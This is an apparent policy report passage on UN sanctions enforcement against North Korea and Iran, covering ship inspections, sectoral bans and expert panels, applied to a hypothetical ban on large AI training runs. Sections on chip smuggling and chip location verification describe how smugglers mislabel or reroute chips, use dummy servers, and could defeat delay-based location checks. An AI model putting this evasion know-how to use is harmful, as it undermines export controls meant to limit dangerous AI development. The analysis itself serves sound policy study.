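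The duty to divert a ship works poorly if the flag state is North Korea itself. Even when another flag state consents to a search, that may not be enough. In May 2011 an American destroyer stopped the *Light*, a ship with a North Korean crew that the United States suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which gave permission to board, but the captain refused and the Americans didn't force their way on. The *Light* eventually turned around and went home with its cargo unsearched.

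In 2013 the Security Council required states to inspect suspicious cargo in their ports, and in 2016 it dropped the need for suspicion. Resolution 2270, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), requires states to inspect all cargo on their territory that comes from North Korea, is going there, or involves a North Korean broker. This applies at airports and in free trade zones as well as at seaports. The resolution also bars states from leasing ships to North Korea, and it requires them to keep suspicious ships out of their ports except for an inspection or in an emergency.

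States began enforcing the inspections within days, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions*. The Philippines detained the *Jin Teng*, one of 31 ships the Council had just placed under an asset freeze. Later that month, the sanctions committee lifted the freeze on the *Jin Teng* and three other ships at China's request, after their owners promised not to use North Korean crews.

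By 2017 North Korea was receiving much of its smuggled oil at sea. A foreign tanker would meet a North Korean one and pump the oil across, so that neither had to risk inspection in port. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* required states to forbid their citizens and ships to take part in such transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels. It also added a penalty for refusing inspection. If a flag state neither allowed a search nor sent the ship to port, or if the ship disobeyed, the Council's sanctions committee had to consider designating the ship for sanctions. If the committee did so, the flag state had to remove the ship from its register. But any single committee member could block the designation.

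Three months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* required states to seize any ship in their ports that they reasonably believed had taken part in banned trade, and allowed them to seize such ships in their territorial waters. The ship need not be carrying anything illegal at the time, so states can seize a tanker that has already delivered its oil. States must also refuse to insure such a ship and must remove it from their registers without waiting for the committee. A ship that loses its registration and isn't registered elsewhere has no nationality, so a foreign warship may board it under the ordinary law of the sea. Lawyers disagree about whether the warship may also seize the cargo.

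### Weaker rules for Iran

Resolution 1929 of 2010 contains the main inspection rules for Iran. It resembles the 2009 resolution on North Korea but leaves out the duty to divert a ship.

| | Iran (resolution 1929) | North Korea (since December 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo in port | Request to inspect if suspicious | Duty to inspect all of it |
| Ship on the high seas | States "may request" an inspection, with the flag state's consent | Request to inspect if suspicious, with the flag state's consent |
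| Flag state refuses | No further duty | Must send the ship to port |
| Banned goods found | Duty to seize them | Duty to seize them |
| The ship itself | No general duty to seize it | Duty to seize it in port if involved in banned trade |
| Fuel and supplies | Banned for suspicious ships | Banned for suspicious ships |

These rules came back with the other Iran sanctions in September 2025, but Russia doesn't recognize their return. A navy that suspected a Russian-flagged ship of carrying missile parts to Iran would have to ask Russia for permission to inspect it, even though Russia considers the ban void.

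### Boarding by force

The Security Council has not authorized states to board a foreign ship by force on the high seas without its flag state's consent under the sanctions on either Iran or North Korea. In September 2017, the United States sought that power in an early draft of resolution 2375, which would have let states use "all necessary measures" to stop and inspect ships the UN had listed. China and Russia objected, and the adopted text kept the requirement for flag state consent.

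The Council has gone further elsewhere. In 1990 it let navies halt shipping to and from Iraq, using whatever measures the circumstances required. In 2016 it allowed inspections off Libya without the flag state's consent if the navy had first tried in good faith to get it. Even this authority has limits in practice. In November 2020 German forces boarded a Turkish freighter, the *Roseline A*, after waiting several hours for Turkey to answer. Turkey then objected, and the Germans abandoned the search.

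Requiring the flag state's consent to board a ship is safer, because a forced boarding can become a battle between two navies, and a government whose ship comes under fire may retaliate elsewhere. But the requirement also lets a state determined to help the program protect any ship under its own flag until the ship enters another country's port.

### The *Chong Chon Gang* and the *Wise Honest*

In July 2013 Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean freighter sailing home from Cuba, as it approached the Panama Canal. Panamanian officials suspected it was carrying drugs. The crew resisted, and workers had to unload some 200,000 sacks of sugar. The sugar covered two MiG-21 fighter aircraft, 15 aircraft engines and parts of anti-aircraft missile systems.

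Cuba said that the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea was going to repair and return them. Panama released the ship in early 2014 for a payment of about $700,000. In 2016 the Council ruled out Cuba's defense by confirming that the arms embargo covers goods sent for repair even if they never change owners.

In March 2018 the *Wise Honest*, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, loaded about 25,000 tonnes of coal at the port of Nampo with its tracking signal off. Indonesia detained the ship in April, and the United States obtained a warrant to seize it that July. American prosecutors argued that the ship came under American law because its operators had paid for maintenance in dollars through American banks. In May 2019 the United States announced that it had taken the ship from Indonesia and had it towed to American Samoa. A court later approved its confiscation.

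Both ships had sailed into waters where another state could act without North Korea's permission. Panama's inspectors were also lucky, since they were looking for something else. The American case depended on a link to dollars that the Council's resolutions don't provide.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments have tried to address the consent problem by arranging consent in advance. In December 2002 Spanish marines stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles legally, so the United States let the delivery continue. A few months later the United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an arrangement for stopping shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles, but it has no treaty, headquarters or budget.

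Members promise to search suspicious ships under their own flags, share intelligence, and "seriously consider" letting other members board their ships. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Some of these let the United States board a ship if the flag state doesn't answer its request within two hours. This solves the problem of officials who can't be reached, but doesn't help if the flag state refuses.

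Two weeks after resolution 1718, RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected the United States to carry out the inspections mainly through the PSI. It noted that China and South Korea were not members and would need persuading. South Korea joined in 2009, but China, through which most of North Korea's trade passes, still hasn't.

The PSI can continue after a UN restriction ends. In October 2023, as the Council's limits on Iran's missile program were about to expire, PSI members issued a statement, published by the German Federal Foreign Office. They called on all states to keep working against the program and promised to uphold the PSI's principles. The statement could keep its signatories cooperating, but it created no legal duty for other states and no new right to board ships.

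### Six tonnes of chips

Ship inspections are much better suited to coal than to chips. The 370 H100s that could reach the proposed ban of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would fit in 47 eight-chip servers. At about 130 kilograms each, they weigh

47 × 130 kilograms = 6,110 kilograms,

or about 6 tonnes. In late 2016 the Council capped North Korea's coal exports at 7.5 million tonnes a year, more than a million times as much. The coal would fill about 300 ships the size of the *Wise Honest*, whereas the servers would fit in a single truck.

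Six tonnes of the *Wise Honest*'s coal were worth about $700. Six tonnes of AI servers cost about $14 million, at $300,000 per server, so a smuggler can easily afford to send them by air. The 37,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP would weigh about 600 tonnes in their servers, which a large cargo plane could carry in roughly six flights. Power and cooling equipment would add much more weight, but a program could buy most of that equipment at home.

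The Council's rules on aircraft would therefore matter more for AI than its rules on ships. In resolution 2270, it told states not to let an aircraft take off, land or fly over their territory if they reasonably believe it carries banned goods, unless it lands for inspection. This gives countries along the route some power, because a plane needs permission to fly over them. But they would have to know about the cargo before the plane arrived, and the program's supporters could route the plane over the sea or friendly states.

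### How smugglers move chips

Smugglers have taken AI chips to China despite the American controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly, so researchers work from advertisements, interviews and gaps in sales figures. Even the lowest estimate is 27 times the number needed for the 10^24 run.

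American prosecutors have described several methods of smuggling AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Others in the scheme allegedly labeled the chips with an invented brand name. Several other American cases from 2025 involve buyers who gave false destinations or sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In a large case brought in 2026, prosecutors allege that sellers set up dummy servers in a warehouse so that inspectors would think the real ones had never left.

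Searching containers would catch some of these shipments, but only if officers knew which containers to open and could recognize the chips inside. The dummy servers suggest that inspectors who later visit the buyer should check serial numbers and run the machines, since an empty case looks much like a working server.

A UN ban would fix a legal weakness in the present system, which is that countries have no general duty to enforce each other's export controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained banned Nvidia chips. Because Singapore has no such duty, the charges concern alleged lies to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Under a Chapter VII measure, Singapore would have to ban the shipment under its own law, and its customs service could seize the goods.

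### Checking where a chip is

Some American lawmakers want to use the chips themselves to help detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for exported AI chips. Sellers would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 recommended that the government explore location verification too.

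The most practical method measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) comes from at most

200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away.

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. A chip that responded to a server in Kuala Lumpur this quickly couldn't be in China, which is nearly 1,900 kilometers away at its closest point. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer.

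Slow networks make the estimate rough. The method could tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but probably not whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centers may be only a few kilometers apart across the border. It also needs trusted servers near the chips, an internet connection, and a key that nobody can copy from the hardware. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, investigators learn that it is missing but not where it went. A sanctioned program can also rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays in Malaysia and passes every check.

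In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that lets data center operators monitor their chips and estimate where they are. Operators choose whether to install it, so it is useful to an honest company worried about theft, but a smuggler can easily leave it out. Nvidia opposes compulsory kill switches and backdoors (hidden ways into a chip) because hackers could use them and customers would lose trust. That argument is strong against a switch that disables chips remotely, but weaker against a signed reply that reveals only a rough location. Still, any code that every chip must run needs careful testing.

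China's objections would be harder to overcome at the UN. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China would be very unlikely to vote to require a location check run by an American company or agency. An international body could run the trusted servers instead, but China would still have to let foreign-designed chips in its data centers respond to those servers. Chinese chipmakers could also sell chips without the feature.

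### Starting at the factory

Some advocates of an AI treaty would start counting chips during production, before anyone can smuggle them. According to the notes to their draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow both parts through packaging and testing to the finished server. Members could then buy monitored chips from one another but could not sell any to countries outside the treaty.

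Starting with a few factories is much easier than searching the world's air cargo. It would also give customs officers a list of serial numbers to check, and would reveal a missing batch even if no one had seen it leave. The same notes suggest banning production of all new AI chips if governments can't monitor it and prevent smuggling. A ban would keep new chips from being diverted, but it would also prevent all their harmless uses, and a program could keep using the chips it already had.

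## From targeted to sectoral sanctions, and what they achieved

Control lists, training bans and cargo inspections are meant to keep a weapons program from getting inputs such as centrifuge steel or a foreign physicist's help. From 2016 the Security Council also tried to cut off North Korea's income through what diplomats call sectoral sanctions. These banned or capped whole branches of trade, including coal and seafood, even when the buyer and seller had nothing to do with weapons.

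Sectoral sanctions target income because money from any source can pay for a missile. In resolution 2397, the UN Security Council acknowledged that the proceeds from coal, textiles, seafood and workers abroad all contributed to North Korea's weapons programs. A ban on income can still work despite some smuggling, because it aims to reduce a total, whereas a ban on inputs can fail if one shipment of the right part gets through. But a government can protect its weapons budget by spending less on everything else, so the weapons program may be the last thing affected.

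North Korea had a lot of room to do that. In 2016 South Korea's ambassador estimated that the North had spent $200 million that year on nuclear weapons and missiles, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016). Its exports earned about $3 billion a year, as reported in The Korea Times' *UN Security Council unanimously adopts new sanctions on N. Korea* (2017). The program's share was therefore about

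$200 million ÷ $3 billion ≈ 7 percent.

On these figures, North Korea could have lost nine-tenths of its export income and still paid for the program. The estimate is rough, and the full cost, including factories and soldiers, was probably higher.

### Coal, textiles and oil

The Council imposed the sectoral sanctions in five resolutions, each after a nuclear test or a launch.

| Resolution | Prompted by | Exports from North Korea | Oil sold to North Korea | Workers abroad |
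|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (March 2016) | Nuclear test in January, satellite launch in February | Coal and iron banned except for "livelihood purposes"; gold and rare earths banned | Aviation fuel banned | No limit |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Nuclear test in September | Coal capped at $400.9 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year; copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues banned | No change | Request for vigilance |
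| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests in July | Coal, iron, lead and seafood banned | No change | Number of work permits frozen |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Nuclear test in September | Textiles banned | Refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year from 2018; crude oil limited to the past year's level | No new work permits |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Intercontinental missile test in November | Farm products, machinery, wood, stone and ships banned | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year, crude at 4 million | All to return within 24 months |

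The exemption in resolution 2270 let countries keep buying North Korean coal for "livelihood purposes", provided the sale didn't raise money for the weapons programs. Income from the same mine could support its workers and fund missiles, so the test had no clear answer. The resolution also didn't specify who would apply the test, which in practice left the decision to the buyer's government. China bought nearly all the coal, and its imports rose in 2016 to about 22 million tonnes, worth about $1.2 billion.

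The cap in resolution 2321 replaced this test with a running total. It had two limits, and the lower one applied. Both correspond to the same price:

$400,870,018 ÷ 7,500,000 tonnes = $53.45 a tonne.

When coal prices were high, buyers reached the dollar limit before the tonnage limit. At $90 a tonne, they could buy only 4.45 million tonnes. With a tonnage limit alone, North Korea would have earned more when the price of coal rose.

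The Council also set a smaller cap of just over 1 million tonnes for the last month of 2016, but Chinese customs recorded imports of about twice that in December. In February 2017 China suspended coal imports for the rest of the year, and in August the Council banned them outright. UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches* notes that this ended the limited livelihood exports. At the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *8019th meeting* (2017), the American ambassador predicted that North Korea would lose a third of its export income, and the French ambassador put the loss at more than $1 billion a year.

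The textile ban a month later was worth another $800 million a year, according to Japan's ambassador. The United Nations reported that, by the American ambassador's calculation, the Council had now banned 90 percent of North Korea's exports. That figure measured how much of the earlier trade had become illegal, so it couldn't show how much would stop.

The oil caps ration what the whole country needs to run everything from missile trucks to farm tractors, but they don't reduce its income. An early American draft of resolution 2375 would have banned all oil sales, but the Council settled for caps. In December it cut the refined oil limit by three quarters, which Reuters (2017) described as a ban on nearly 90 percent of refined oil exports to the country. Crude oil supplies, most of which come through a pipeline from China, stayed at about the existing level.

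Resolution 2397 requires each supplier to report its refined oil sales to the sanctions committee every 30 days. The committee's secretary adds them up and alerts all governments when the total reaches 75, 90 and 95 percent of the cap. At 95 percent, all sales must stop for the rest of the year. But the secretary can count only what suppliers report. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korea had already passed the cap through tanker-to-tanker transfers at sea, and asked it to halt further sales. China and Russia wanted more evidence, and because the committee decides by consensus, this blocked the request.

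### Why China and Russia agreed, and then stopped

China and Russia didn't want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, and each test violated resolutions they had voted for. They also didn't want its economy to collapse, because that could bring refugees or American troops to their borders with North Korea. They therefore treated the sanctions as a way to restart the Six-Party Talks, negotiations among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States that had stalled in 2008. Russia's ambassador called the measures of March 2016 "quite harsh" but said they left the door open to talks. In November another Russian diplomat, Vladimir Safronkov, warned against using the new resolution to smother the North Korean economy.

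In 2017 the two governments proposed their own plan, under which North Korea would suspend its tests and the United States and South Korea would suspend their large military exercises. China also wanted the United States to act on four assurances: no regime change, no forced collapse, no hurried reunification, and no troops north of the 38th parallel, near the present border. After the September vote, Russia complained that the resolution's sponsors had been reluctant to reaffirm these assurances.

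China and Russia obtained concessions in the texts. The Council exempted Russian coal that passes through the North Korean port of Rajin, and existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea. The December resolution gave countries 24 months to send home North Korean workers, most of whom were employed in China and Russia. The first proposal was 12 months, and Reuters reported that the change was made at the last minute. The American ambassador's warning that "we will act to stop it ourselves" probably also helped persuade them, because both governments preferred sanctions to war.

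In the December resolution, the Council also promised to restrict oil further if North Korea tested another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed those tests in 2022. The United States then proposed halving the oil caps, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022). Several members objected that the existing caps already left the country short of oil and that a deeper cut could hurt ordinary people. The United States reduced the proposed cut to 25 percent, which would have lowered the caps to 375,000 barrels of refined oil and 3 million of crude.

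The draft would also have banned tobacco sales to North Korea, simplified humanitarian exemptions, and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a hacking organization that investigators link to a theft of more than $600 million in digital currency that March. That sum was three times the 2016 estimate of the weapons program's annual cost. China and Russia offered to support a statement without new sanctions, but Security Council Report found no sign that they had circulated a text for one. They apparently skipped the last round of negotiations.

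On 26 May 2022, thirteen Council members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it. China's ambassador blamed "flip-flop" American policies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022). He argued that North Korea had taken steps to reduce tension in 2018 and received nothing in return. Russia's ambassador called further sanctions inhumane. The American ambassador answered that North Korea had launched 23 ballistic missiles that year and that the Council was breaking its promise.

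China's complaint had some basis, since the Council had not lifted any sanctions after North Korea paused its long-range tests. But the veto also came three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Russia had little reason to help the United States. Keeping the 2017 promise required a new vote, so it depended on relations among the permanent members at the time. If China and Russia had accepted it in advance, the Council could have written resolution 2397 so that the oil cut took effect automatically at the next launch.

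### Coercing, constraining and signaling

Sanctions can coerce a government into changing its policy, constrain it by making the policy slower or more expensive to carry out, or signal to it and to other countries that it has broken a rule. Sanctions that fail to coerce may still constrain or signal. If sanctions lead North Korea to build fewer weapons but not to give them up, they have constrained it without coercing it.

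The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, scored more than 60 episodes of UN sanctions since 1991 for effectiveness. Its results appear in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. An episode is a period in which the sanctions and their aims stayed much the same. The researchers counted one as effective only if the aim was largely met and the UN sanctions made a real contribution.

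| Purpose | Share of episodes that were effective |
|---|---|
| Coercing | 10 percent |
| Constraining | 28 percent |
| Signaling | 27 percent |

These rates are a rough starting point, but most of the episodes concerned civil wars rather than weapons programs, and the study ended before the Council imposed its harshest measures on North Korea. UN sanctions also nearly always accompany other measures, such as negotiations, military force or a single country's own sanctions, so the researchers had to judge how much the UN sanctions contributed. Other experts could reasonably have given different scores.

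### What happened to North Korea's trade

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, estimates its trade from other countries' records. According to KOTRA, exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to $1.8 billion in 2017 and about $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 percent in two years. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. In 2024 recorded exports were still about $360 million.

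Recorded trade overstates North Korea's loss of income because it leaves out smuggling. The UN panel of experts estimated that North Korea shipped 3.7 million tonnes of banned coal in the first eight months of 2019, worth about $370 million. North Korea also imported $2.6 billion of goods in 2018, more than ten times its recorded exports, and must have covered the difference with savings, credit or hidden income. It later began selling weapons to Russia, including millions of artillery shells for the war in Ukraine, worth billions of dollars by outside estimates.

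North Korea wanted the sectoral sanctions gone. At a summit with President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the parts of five of the resolutions adopted in 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. Trump refused, and the meeting ended early. The sanctions had given the United States something to trade, but Trump thought one complex was too little in return when North Korea had other nuclear sites.

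North Korea's arsenal kept growing under the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the country had 10 to 20 nuclear warheads in early 2017 and about 50 in early 2025. In 2023 North Korea first flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which takes less preparation to launch than a liquid-fueled one. The sanctions may have kept the arsenal smaller than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can measure that. They also came late, since North Korea had already carried out five nuclear tests and flown missiles of intercontinental range by the time the Council banned its coal exports outright.

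### Effects on ordinary people

Many North Koreans were already short of food when the Council imposed the harshest measures. In resolution 2375, the Council cited UN findings that well over half the population lacked secure access to food and medical care and nearly a quarter suffered from chronic malnutrition. These figures describe the situation before most of the sectoral bans, though critics sometimes quote such figures as effects of sanctions.

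Later evidence shows harm, but not how much of it sanctions caused. After the 2018 harvest, two UN food agencies estimated that 10 million people, about 40 percent of North Korea's population, urgently needed food. They blamed drought, heat, floods, and shortages of fuel, fertilizer and spare parts. The sanctions restricted fuel and spare parts, so they probably made a bad harvest worse.

The sanctions also hindered aid agencies. The machinery and metal bans covered water pumps and some hospital equipment, so agencies needed exemptions from the committee, which could take months. Banks refused to transfer money even for permitted work. A 2019 report commissioned by Korea Peace Now, a campaign for a peace treaty, estimated that delays and funding shortfalls led to 3,968 deaths in 2018, mostly of children under five. The estimate relied on the assumption that full aid would have saved a known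 number of lives, and it attributed to sanctions some funding gaps that may have had other causes. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of Covid-19. Nearly all foreign aid workers left, and trade fell to less than $1 billion that year. The effects of sanctions after that are almost impossible to separate from those of the closure.

The North Korean government bears much of the responsibility, because it chose to spend on missiles while people were hungry. But the Council knew the government's priorities when it adopted measures that would reduce the whole country's income, and it relied on exemptions to protect the people most likely to suffer.

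### Workers who never went home

Workers abroad should have been one of North Korea's easier sources of income to cut off, because they live in identifiable places, they need visas, and governments know who employs them. In 2017 American officials estimated that there were about 100,000 of them, earning the state more than $500 million a year. Resolution 2397 required nearly all of them to leave by 22 December 2019.

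The MSMT, the group of eleven governments that monitors the sanctions, estimated in September 2026 that North Korea still had 35,600 to 101,280 workers abroad, in at least 17 countries. The workers brought the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, so the income may be higher than before the ban. Nearly all of them are in China and Russia, according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by the British foreign ministry.

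| Country | Estimated workers |
|---|---|
| China | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000 to 30,000 |

China sent 10,000 to 20,000 workers home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. Russia admits workers on student visas, and some build military drones at a factory in Tatarstan. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. The average wage in Russia is about $7,500 a year, which gives

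15,000 × $7,500 = $112.5 million, or 30,000 × $7,500 = $225 million.

The rest must come mainly from China or from better-paid people, such as computer programmers, who may earn up to $10,000 a month.

The estimates vary widely because outsiders can see little inside either country. All eleven governments also oppose North Korea's weapons program and have an interest in showing that the sanctions need better enforcement. But even their lowest estimate is far above the near-zero number the resolution requires, and most of the workers are in two permanent members of the Security Council that voted for the ban.

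### Iran's centrifuges

The UN restricted inputs to Iran's nuclear program but never banned its oil exports. In the preamble to resolution 1929, however, the Security Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and the program, and the European Union and the United States used that wording to justify going further. In 2012 the EU banned Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for it. Exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over 1 million in 2013, and Iran's currency lost more than half its value.

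Its enrichment program grew under both.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006, first UN sanctions | About 330 | Below 5 percent |
| November 2013, interim deal | About 19,000 | Nearly 20 percent |
| January 2016, limits of the 2015 deal in force | 6,104 | 3.67 percent |
| June 2025, before the Israeli and American strikes | More than 20,000 | 60 percent |

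The input bans probably slowed Iran's work on better centrifuges. Most of the machines it had installed by 2013 were IR-1s, an inefficient design from the 1970s, and its faster models needed carbon fiber and special steel that Iran struggled to buy. Sanctions don't account for all of the delay, since the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges around 2010.

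The 2015 deal reduced Iran's nuclear program, which sanctions alone had not done. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, sent some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. It then exceeded the limits step by step.

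In September 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June. The agency treats 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would provide, after further enrichment,

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs.

France's ambassador gave a similar figure, about ten, in September 2026, according to Arab News. Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. The strikes damaged the enrichment plants far more quickly than any trade ban could have. Inspectors can't establish what happened to the uranium, because Iran has since denied them access. A US-Iranian agreement in June 2026 paused later fighting and gave the two sides 60 days to reach a nuclear deal. The agreement expired on 17 August without a deal, and the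 United States resumed its strikes.

### Did sanctions bring Iran to the table?

Many American officials credited the oil and banking sanctions with the 2015 deal. The timing supports this view. Iran's economy shrank sharply in 2012, voters elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 after he promised to get sanctions lifted, and his government signed an interim deal that November. Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions for the American negotiating team, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017) that pressure works when the pain exceeds the target's resolve and the target can see what it must do to end the pain.

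Trita Parsi, a supporter of diplomacy with Iran, gives more weight to an American concession in *Losing an Enemy* (2017). Iran had refused for years to give up all enrichment. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, before Rouhani's election, American officials indicated they could accept a limited enrichment program. Parsi argues that Iran had responded to sanctions by installing more centrifuges, which gave it something to trade, and that the deal came only when the United States dropped a demand Iran would never meet.

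The two accounts are largely compatible. Sanctions relief was much of what the United States could offer in exchange for the centrifuges, but Iran would still have had no acceptable deal to sign without the concession. After 2018 the United States reduced Iran's oil exports even further than before, to well below 1 million barrels a day for a time, but demanded much more, including an end to all enrichment. Iran enriched to 60 percent instead. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because other things had changed too, including Iran's trust in American promises, but it counts against the view that enough economic pain will produce a deal on any terms.

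### A sectoral ban for AI

A targeted AI measure would stop sales of advanced chips to a particular program and the firms that serve it. A sectoral measure would cover the whole country. It could ban the supply of all advanced semiconductors, the machines and materials used to make them, and data-center equipment such as servers, network switches, large cooling systems and transformers. A front company could no longer evade the ban by changing its name, because the ban would apply to every buyer in the country. Exporters also wouldn't have to find out what a buyer intended to do with the goods.

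The Council could start with a cap, which it adopted only later for coal. If it limited only the number of chips, the buyer would choose the most powerful ones available, just as a coal cap set only in tonnes would favor the most valuable coal. By total processing performance, 10,000 H200s equal about 67,000 H20s. A better cap would limit both the number of chips and their combined performance, whichever was reached first. A purpose test, such as an exemption for "commercial use", would repeat the trouble with the livelihood exemption for coal, because a cloud company can serve shops during the day and train a dangerous model at night.

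A government could still give the program first claim on whatever chips remained. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 of them, or 3.7 percent. The country could lose 96 percent of its chips and still complete the run by taking computing power from its hospitals, banks and universities. A ban on sales would leave the country's existing chips in place. It would stop the stock from growing and make worn-out chips hard to replace, so it would work best against a country that had few chips to begin with.

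Cutting income might work better against some AI companies than it did against North Korea's weapons program. A nuclear program consumes money, but a leading AI developer pays for part of its computing with subscriptions and fees from business customers, many of them abroad. The Council could forbid foreigners to buy those services, which would directly reduce the developer's income. However, a state that wanted the program badly enough could replace the lost revenue from its own budget.

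The largest difference is how much the sanctions would cost everyone else. North Korea sold about $3 billion of goods a year before the bans, and most countries could stop buying its coal and clothing with little economic loss. China imported about $386 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, nearly 130 times as much. A ban on advanced circuits would affect only part of that trade, but suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would lose some of their best customers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China. Such companies fund new products from their sales, so a ban would also slow work outside the target country.

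A large economy can retaliate too, as China did with its controls on rare earth minerals. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's factory in Dongguan. The chips were simple and often cost a few cents each, but within weeks Honda had to stop production at a car plant in Mexico, and European carmakers warned they might have to close production lines.

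Sanctions can hurt the countries that apply them. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets any state with special economic problems caused by a Security Council measure consult the Council about a solution, but it doesn't entitle that state to compensation. China bore most of the trade lost to sanctions on North Korea. If the Council banned chip sales to a major economy, dozens of countries could report such problems at once, and some of them would probably keep selling.

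## Expert panels and the vetoes that ended them

The Security Council needs someone to document cases where governments keep trading with a sanctioned country, as some did with North Korea in coal and oil. A panel of independent experts did this for North Korea from 2009 until 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A similar panel for Iran was formally re-established in 2025, but Russia and China blocked every appointment to it and then vetoed its renewal.

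### How the North Korea panel worked

In resolution 1874, the UN Security Council asked the Secretary-General to create a group of up to seven experts for one year, "acting under the direction of the Committee". Their job was to collect information on how states applied the sanctions, look into violations and recommend improvements. The Council renewed the mandate every year and added an eighth expert in 2013. The experts had worked in fields such as missile technology, customs, shipping and finance, according to the United Nations. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) notes that the panel always included an expert from each of the five permanent members, plus Japan and South Korea.

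The experts couldn't force anyone to help them, because the Council had only urged states to cooperate. They couldn't search a warehouse or demand a bank's records. They wrote to governments and companies with questions, and they traveled to countries that invited them, often to examine cargo that customs officers had seized. If a government ignored a letter, the panel could publish that it had received no answer.

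Many investigations began with intelligence from a member state, which first removed anything that could reveal its source. According to 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), the panel carefully corroborated this material before publishing it. It followed a Council working group's 2006 guidance to use documents and first-hand observation where possible, find independent sources that agree, and give the accused a chance to reply. The panel printed many of the documents in long annexes, so readers who distrusted the intelligence could at least check the invoices and shipping papers.

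The panel usually reported twice a year and produced twenty reports, the last of them 615 pages long. Aaron Arnold, its finance expert from 2019 to 2021, stresses in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that the experts wrote by consensus, so the Russian and Chinese members had agreed to the text. Consensus made the reports hard to dismiss as Western propaganda, but it also gave each expert influence over what the others could publish.

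The arguments were often about publishing the panel's reports. The panel finished its first full report in May 2010, but the Council didn't circulate it until November. The Chinese expert refused to sign the 2011 report, and China blocked its official release, though it soon leaked. In 2018 the panel changed a report after Russia objected to passages about Russian violations, and the United States then blocked the altered version. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes. When another report leaked in 2023, Chinese officials questioned whether the panel's members respected confidentiality.

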